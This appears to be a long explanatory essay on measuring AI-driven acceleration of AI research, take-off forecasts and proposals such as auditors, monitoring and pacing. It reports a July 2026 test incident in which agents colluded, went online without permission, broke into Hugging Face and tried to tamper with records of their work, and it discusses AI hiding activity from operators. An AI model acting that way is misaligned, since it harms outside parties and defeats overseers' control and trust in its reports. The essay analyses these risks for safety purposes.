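Faster staff also don't speed up AI progress in proportion, since experiments still need chips and time. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other speeds, then roughly

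$$\text{pace of progress} = (\text{speed of staff})^{0.4}.$$

In the invented example, the rise from 1% to 26% would then speed up AI progress by only about 10%, which would be hard to detect. Doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work five to six times as fast. Redwood Research estimated in April that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which would speed up progress by about a fifth. The exponent is a guess, and if it is lower, even very large gains in staff speed would be hard to detect in the pace of progress.

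### Research that other people would accept

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This need for supervision limits how many agents one researcher can run at once.

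Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Even a few of these failures can matter a lot if a project can't continue until someone fixes the bug.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

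This is useful evidence because the judges knew the questions well and unpublished work is unlikely to be in a model's training data. But it covers only two cases, and authors may judge other people's attempts at their own questions harshly. Other automated research has done better. Chan and colleagues describe a system that produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top conference, though workshops usually accept more modest papers than the conferences do.

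AI has also beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem. Such successes are easiest to get on problems where answers can be scored. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed suggest that agents can do nearly all the engineering in a project and still not produce research that experts would accept.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold for the risks of automated research, so it has to estimate how much AI has already sped up that progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, it estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above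 2x plausible.

In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the same card.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, giving outsiders their first detailed look at the company's data. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the findings on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

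METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. By the rough formula above, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast to produce that gain. This is much more than Redwood Research estimated in April, but much less than the 12 times employees reported.

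METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the September system card. A contribution of 1.7 from AI is below 2, and METR had newer data, including scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the August public report understated the acceleration. One indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

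The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval makes it look. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Another is that its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

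The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Epoch AI's public index rose at close to its earlier pace through September 2026, and thezvi thinks someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that the company's rate of progress had barely changed. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

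Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

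METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Its assessment is therefore much better evidence than a staff poll, but it still depends on data that one company chose to share.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

If METR is right, AI is already noticeably speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more chips or researchers, whereas Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the year METR studied.

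Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate but think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. If the engineers exaggerated as much as other surveys suggest people do, the loop was weaker than estimated, though models released since then may have strengthened it.

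The next few years should show whether the doubling was a one-time increase. If it happened because coding agents became good enough for everyday use, the pace should settle at the new level. If the loop is getting stronger, the pace should keep rising as AI improves, even if computing and staff grow no faster than before.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Its interviews suggest that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

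The acceleration may also be limited to a narrow range of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the six models that fell short of its standard for an employee included the two with the highest scores on its index. This fits the breadth growth model, in which progress can speed up on well-specified tasks without speeding up as much in ordinary jobs.

### What outside researchers want to measure

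Tadepalli complains that there is no agreed way to measure how much AI research is automated, and that each company publishes different statistics. For example, readers can't tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's "research intern" which company has automated more.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends combining them, because each can mislead on its own. Some measure what AI can do, such as tests of research ability and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others track what a company does with AI, including how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

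One proposed measure of automation is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. Spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. If a company says AI leads a quarter of its research but still hires as many researchers per chip as before, it may be using AI mainly as an assistant. But capital's share can also rise because a company buys chips to train larger models, so Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how a company divides its computing among different uses.

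They want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, because automation could speed up one more than the other. According to Mint, Anthropic has published figures showing that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing for its AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the part driven by AI. But Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing.

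To judge whether an explosion is possible, Tadepalli most wants better data on how quickly AI gets more research done per unit of computing. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Economists could use those figures to estimate the returns to research effort much more reliably than by counting papers or employees.

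Companies are unlikely to publish such figures if rivals could learn from them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry. Outsiders could then see whether research was accelerating without learning any one company's methods.

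## What each model predicts for take-off

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do nearly all human work, even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, as METR thinks. They also disagree about how fast the last part of the change will be and how much warning people will get. They measure different things, and only some of them expect faster AI research to speed up AI research further.

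### Measuring speed by world output

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a one-year period. AI Impacts gives this definition alongside older ones by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a take-off slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

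Christiano's "slow" take-off would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and extraordinarily fast by historical economic standards. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

Christiano expected a slow take-off because he thought a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI would come first and would already transform the economy. In an exchange between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected this. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

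Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has a predecessor, but he did not accept that a predecessor with 95% of that system's technology must have even 10% of its effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques in his view, yet it broke the trend in how well Go programs played.

He also thought that some effects depend on crossing a threshold. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would behave well to avoid getting caught, but one that could hide everything might not. Regulation could also keep progress from showing up in economic statistics, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if testing and approval take up nearly all the time.

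Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden leap was again the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make each AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Christiano's argument gives a reason why AI might develop differently from brains, but it doesn't establish that progress will be smooth.

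Events since 2021 support Christiano on one point, because AI became very useful for programming long before it could replace programmers' other work. They have not settled the argument about output, since both views are compatible with ordinary growth at this stage.

The test also has a weakness. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while its share of the economy was too small to affect total growth. A reply to the essay works through a simple case in which AI output is just added to human output.

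Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples annually. Over four years AI output rises from about 1 unit to 100, so total output roughly doubles, from 101 to 200. In the fifth year total output doubles again, to 400. This take-off is slow by Christiano's test.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 12.5 units to 125. In the four years before that, the economy grows by only about an eighth, so the take-off counts as fast on the test. Because AI output grows smoothly in both cases, a fast result is weak evidence that AI made a sudden leap.

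### Davidson's 2023 model

Forecasters have long tried to predict advanced AI from trends in computing power. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain and got a median date of 2050.

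*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's method by letting AI speed up its own development. It measured take-off by coverage. Take-off starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

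Like GATE, Davidson's model ties coverage to effective compute, which he calculated from three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software quality}\times\text{computing per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how long it would take to cross this gap, first without any help from AI and then with it:

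| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Same model, with AI speeding up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | about 3 |

The two middle rows come closest to directly comparing breadth growth with a performance explosion. Coverage has to rise by the same amount in both, but AI's contribution to research and growth cuts the time from 12 years to 5. The simulations give even shorter times, partly because many assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. If so, AI may already be doing most of that research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

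Take-off lasts longer when Davidson measures it by AI research tasks alone, with a median of 4.3 years, because the count starts earlier.

Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. If such AI is easier to build than he assumed, it arrives sooner and take-off is faster. But if the difficulty stays the same, a faster take-off means a later arrival. In Davidson's companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, making take-off two years shorter delays full automation by three years, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives later and has less time to help with the rest.

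His own estimates were a 10% chance that take-off would last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years. He also expected deployment to take longer than the growth in ability. If people kept AI under control, he thought companies would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%.

The breadth growth model casts most doubt on the assumption that more effective compute brings AI steadily closer to doing every task. Davidson acknowledged that he had modelled software and computing but not data or practice environments. He also thought AI might automate 20% of tasks using special strengths such as memory and speed, and that the rest might then prove much harder. This was his main reason for giving a 40% chance that take-off would last more than five years.

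His three-year estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023 he thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks and that full automation was unlikely before 2030.

His later work is about what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress from software and computing combined, though the explosion would come from software alone. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

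These estimates concern a later stage than the earlier three-year figure, so they don't replace it. For example, automating AI research could take ten years, and the next year could then bring a decade of progress.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also considered loops that include better chip technology or the whole process of making chips. They thought these wider loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast, even if a software explosion never happened or soon ran out. An early slowdown in software progress would therefore not rule out a fast take-off later.

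### Forecasts made in 2026

A forecast's date can depend more on how the milestone is defined than on the forecaster's view of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to use the machines, was 2116. Even with the same definition, rewording the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

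Forecasts from 2026 use other definitions. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate their MIT survey of written work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It also surveyed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) offers a scenario in which growth soon levels off.

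| Source | What it forecasts | Result | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Success on text-based tasks, with no editing needed | 88–97% on most tasks by 2030 | Gradual breadth growth at the recent pace |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | Performance explosion, starting with coding |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Panel judgement, with no single model |
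| Ge and colleagues | METR's time horizon | Levels off after mid-2026 without a new breakthrough | Successive one-time gains, with no feedback loop |

An Automated Coder in 2028 would be compatible with all of these results, with the possible exception of the last. An AI company could do without human programmers while AI still made too many mistakes in ordinary office work and fell far short of the best lawyers.

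The MIT forecast extends the survey's estimated trend, in which the odds of success grow by a little over 40% a year, or about ninefold in six years. For a task of median length, that raises the success rate from about 57% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 92% in 2030. At the stricter standard of an average worker's quality, the forecast for 2030 is 85–96%, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that near-perfect success could take until about 2035.

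They call the forecast an upper bound because growth in computing or improvements in algorithms and hardware could slow. This is reasonable if progress has no strong feedback loop. Someone who expects AI to accelerate AI research would not accept the recent pace as an upper bound.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more explicit about this uncertainty. It extrapolates trends in computing and expects AI to solve many existing benchmarks by 2030, but lists automated research among the things that could break the trend. It also declines to predict when AI will match people at all cognitive work, because current benchmarks may leave out the tasks hardest for AI, and AI had not yet made measurable progress on some tasks.

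Its example of such a task was proving a substantial new theorem without help. Since that report, scores on Epoch AI's own research-level mathematics problems have risen from a few per cent to nearly 100%. A lack of visible progress on a task is evidently a poor reason to expect it to stay difficult.

The expert panel's dates are late partly because its definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would take almost complete coverage at a high standard. The dates are also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

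In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But if benchmarks favour the fields where AI advances fastest, some of the experts' caution about other fields may still be justified.

### How the coding forecast works

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before the first-quarter update. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats automating coding as the first of three stages. AI must then acquire research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, before an intelligence explosion. So even this performance model requires AI to handle more of AI research than coding.

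A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), proposes a simpler way to date the Automated Coder. Let $u$ be how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

$$u(t)-1=(u_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is the present speed-up and $d$ is the time the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo puts $u_0$ at 2, but the evidence is unclear. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4.

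These differences change the forecast considerably. If the gain doubles every six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about 2.3 years, while starting from 4 would bring it forward by almost ten months. The problems with productivity surveys therefore directly affect the forecast, and better measurements would improve it more than a more complicated formula would.

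Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes an even narrower prediction, which covers only software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days.

If this turned out to be right, AI would complete some projects that take a person years but still couldn't reliably do tasks that take a person a week. Its success in a narrow range of work would be weak evidence of how much other work it could do.

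### Growth that runs out

Ge and colleagues argue that recent progress may reflect a one-time gain from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024. A new technology often improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so several in succession can look like continuous exponential growth.

They represent a model's time horizon $h$ as the product of its basic ability $b$ and a boost from reasoning $r$:

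$$h(t)=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr)$$

Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their importance. When this formula is fitted to METR's data, basic ability passes its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning is projected to do so in June 2026. The resulting projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

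They also fitted a single S-curve to the time horizon and got a midpoint of June 2025. This simpler version already looks wrong. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR was using a larger set of tasks by then, but GPT-5's horizon on that set was 214 minutes, which still implies a ceiling of no more than about seven hours.

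The single S-curve had fitted the earlier data much better than an exponential did, but that comparison was misleading because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A 20% error is two seconds for a model with a ten-second horizon and half an hour for one with a 2.5-hour horizon, so the newest models largely determined the result. They acknowledge that the comparison was not rigorous, partly because they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

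The two-part version is harder to judge. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic accelerated in the year to October 2026 counts against a plateau, although METR used a different measure and relied heavily on unreleased models. The model also allows for further breakthroughs, so Ge and colleagues could attribute the acceleration to one. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

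Their hypothesis would count against both models of progress if nothing replaced reasoning as a source of gains. But breadth growth could continue even if the time horizon plateaued, because developers could spend years applying existing methods to fields they had neglected.

### How much warning people would get

At the pace found in the MIT survey, AI would take about six years to go from 50% to 90% success on a typical written task. Workers would see it become useful, then good, then usually better than an average colleague. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments have several years to prepare, but warn that workers may find few text-based tasks to move to, because AI is improving at nearly all of them.

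In a performance explosion, the clearest early signs would appear inside a few AI companies. Office workers might notice little until the companies released much better systems. Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold pace within about 17 months of full automation, which is less time than many governments need to pass a law. How much warning people had would depend less on when AI first became useful than on how soon outsiders learned that research had accelerated.

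Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose in advance which signs would make them revise their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. This sign is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as automation. By Anthropic's figures, the company was far past 50% by August 2026 if work on which AI only collaborates counts, but about halfway to 50% if AI has to lead.

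### Observations that would separate the models

The most direct evidence for a software explosion would be progress that speeds up while computing power stays fixed. No leading company keeps its chips and staff constant, so researchers have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from growth in either. A chip shortage that stopped a company's computing power from growing would provide a natural test. Continued acceleration would then support the explosion model, while a prompt slowdown would count strongly against it.

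A widening gap between internal and released systems would also fit an explosion. If a company releases models six months after finishing them and ability grows by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is seven points, and doubling the pace would double the gap. But a company can also widen the gap by delaying release for safety testing. Dividing the gap by the delay would show whether progress had sped up, provided the company disclosed both figures.

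Both models allow AI to catch up in fields where it is weak, but for different reasons. Under breadth growth, each field should improve after developers collect data and practice problems for it. After an explosion in AI research, many fields should improve at about the same time, including some that nobody had targeted. Outsiders can track scores in each field but rarely know what a company trained on, so they may not be able to tell which of these happened.

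The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work may be easier to observe. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects AI research to come first, partly because researchers can use AI in their own work without persuading customers or regulators. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to do much ordinary office work before it fully takes over research. If AI took over research first and office work a few months later, that would support the explosion model. A gap of ten years would suggest that skill in research doesn't readily carry over to office work.

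| Observation | Breadth growth predicts | Performance explosion predicts | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating at fixed computing and staff | No | Yes | Not directly; METR has estimated AI's contribution at Anthropic |
| Internal systems pull further ahead, after allowing for release delays | Little change | Yes | METR has seen one company's unreleased scores; no regular public measure |
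| Weak fields catch up | One at a time, as developers target them | Many at once, after research accelerates | Partly, through tests such as OSWorld and the Remote Labor Index |
| Delay between automated AI research and automated office work | Long, or office work comes first | Short, with research first | Separate measures exist, but no common scale |
| Cost of making AI competent in another field | Stays high or rises | Falls quickly | Only the companies could, and they publish too little |
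| World economic growth | Rises over years as AI spreads | May change little until late | Yes, in national statistics, but with a delay |

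## What each model implies for safer development

Under the breadth growth model, AI masters one kind of work after another, so people can make it safe where it is used. A hospital can test a system that reads scans, and a regulator can bar its use on patients until it works. Under the performance explosion model, AI research accelerates first, and the most dangerous systems may spend months inside a laboratory before any customer sees them. Rules about use would then come too late.

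### Services that stop when the job is done

Drexler meant his model of AI as a collection of services partly as a safety design. He would have developers give each system one job, with a deadline, a limited budget and a penalty for side effects. These limits are meant to avoid what people usually fear, a single agent that pursues its own goals for as long as it can. For example, a system that has an hour to design a bridge gains nothing by seizing a data centre that would not be useful until next year.

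He would also have some systems propose solutions and others look for faults in them. If the critics have different abilities and roles, and remember nothing from earlier rounds, they have little chance to collude with the systems they are checking.

Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous agent despite this design. According to *Book Review* (2019), the blog Slate Star Codex's review of his report, he hopes that people will by then have superhuman services to detect the agent, plan a response and develop weapons against it. The services would have to exist before the agent and work about as fast as it does. Both are more likely if AI spreads field by field than if one laboratory pulls far ahead.

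The review also doubts that narrow services can do everything people want. A system planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for example, would have few past cases to learn from, so it would need common sense drawn from many other fields. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a bounded service. Language models are evidence for this, since one model can translate a letter or summarise a report and then stop.

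But the same models weaken another of his claims, that general agents would be complicated to build and would offer little that services could not. Developers now turn a general model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work for hours. Many customers would rather hand over a whole project than manage 20 services, so competition rewards the more general product.

An incident in July 2026 showed how bounded tasks can go wrong. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own work.

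Drexler could fairly reply that these agents were nothing like his independent critics with different roles. Still, the incident shows that assigning systems separate tasks does not keep them separate unless the technical barriers hold. It also happened during testing, so Drexler's argument that basic AI research could safely run with little human involvement, as long as people supervised its applications, now looks too optimistic.

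### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a simpler limit, that nobody should combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) by roughly this combination. Such a system could do nearly all human intellectual tasks without supervision, at or above expert level, and could learn new ones efficiently.

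A system can be useful with only one or two of these three properties. AlphaFold is extremely good at one job, predicting the shapes of proteins. A chat assistant has wide knowledge but acts only on request. The essay's alternative to AGI is "Tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control.

The case for limiting the combination is based on what it makes possible. In one of the essay's examples, an AGI runs much of a research hospital, from diagnosis to clinical trials. In another, an AGI helps a criminal organisation hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once. A limit would prevent both uses but leave most current products legal.

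It may be too late to keep generality and intelligence apart. If Mollick is right that Fable 5.2 nearly matches most experts, autonomy is the main property left to restrict. But it is also the easiest to add, because a customer can write a short program that keeps sending an assistant its next instruction.

The limit also has a gap that matters if the performance explosion model is right. An AI that is superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else has autonomy and intelligence but not generality, so the limit would allow it even though it could start an explosion. A rule that targeted AI research directly would close this gap.

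### Arriving early and going slowly

Another way to use the breadth growth model is to release AI gradually and learn from each generation before the next arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the most developed case for this. In it, two outsiders reconstruct the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though they don't fully accept the argument.

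A slow take-off gives governments time to write rules and people time to adapt to AI. If it is also continuous, AI's abilities don't suddenly outgrow the available safeguards. Researchers can then use each generation of AI to help *align* the next, which means making it behave as people intend.

The argument's surprising claim is that take-off will probably be slower if it starts soon. Only a few companies now lead the field, and most acknowledge the dangers, so they may find it easier to coordinate today than a larger group would later. A late start could also let more unused computing power build up, which is called a *compute overhang*. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years while the stock of chips doubles every year. When the ban ends, a company can immediately train with four times as much computing power, and abilities may jump.

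The argument also assumes that a month during take-off is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems. One commenter on the essay estimates that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later, since chips would keep improving. By that estimate, a pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two months now. Another commenter considers a later month ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose more than it gained.

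Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much the same premise but reaches the opposite practical conclusion, that development should slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about these problems from today's models, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the danger.

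The main objection to the original case is that nobody can simply choose a slow take-off. One commenter writes, "Takeoff speeds are mostly a function of the technology, not company choices." A company could hurry to reach powerful AI early and then find that $r$ is well above 1. It would have given up time before take-off without gaining any during it.

A further comment shows how much depends on this, using made-up chances of survival:

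| Possible world | Companies hurry | Companies hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off is fast whatever they do, and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Spare computing strongly affects take-off, and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average if both are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

Hurrying comes out far ahead, but only because of the 50% figure, which no evidence supports. The first row is also based on the assumption that holding back achieves almost nothing. Someone who thinks the extra time could solve hard alignment problems would put a much larger number there.

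If breadth growth is right, gradual release should also give institutions years to adapt. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, and better protection against governments misusing AI. They also want citizens to have AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses. Safeguards like these can take years to build. Under breadth growth, governments could improve them as they learned from AI's effects, while in an explosion they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

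### Seeing inside the laboratories

People who expect an explosion want governments to examine how companies use AI systems internally before selling them. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting rules, including California's and New York's AI laws, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They want companies to disclose measures of automation, how they decide to use an internal system more widely, how they supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

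Reports alone may miss problems, so another proposal is to place independent auditors inside some AI companies. American nuclear and banking regulators already use similar arrangements. An auditor who sees the work every day can notice when a company's practice differs from its paperwork.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues explain that such auditors should look for an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. At Anthropic, for example, contributors now merge eight times as much code as they used to. The same number of reviewers working at the same speed could read only about an eighth of it as carefully as before.

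AI can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed records of their work, which other AI systems can search for errors. People can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Whether this is enough depends partly on whether researchers still understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake. It would be especially worrying if defects and the use of AI for important decisions rose at the same time.

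### Proposals to pace AI research

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They asked for the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

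Amodei went further in September. He wanted a slower pace for two reasons. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the second may require limited antitrust exemptions, since rivals are not normally allowed to agree to slow down together.

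Amodei would use the extra time to improve alignment, testing, everyday operations such as monitoring, and *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model). This answers the old complaint that a slowdown has no purpose, but it doesn't show that a year or two would be enough. Amodei also admits that current interpretability methods are still limited.

Chan and colleagues offer governments a wider choice of tools. A government could cap how much AI abilities may rise in a given period, or allow further development only with good monitoring. It could require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. It could also arrange with data centres to stop particular research programs in an emergency. They warn that officials could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favourite.

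OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for the next step. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

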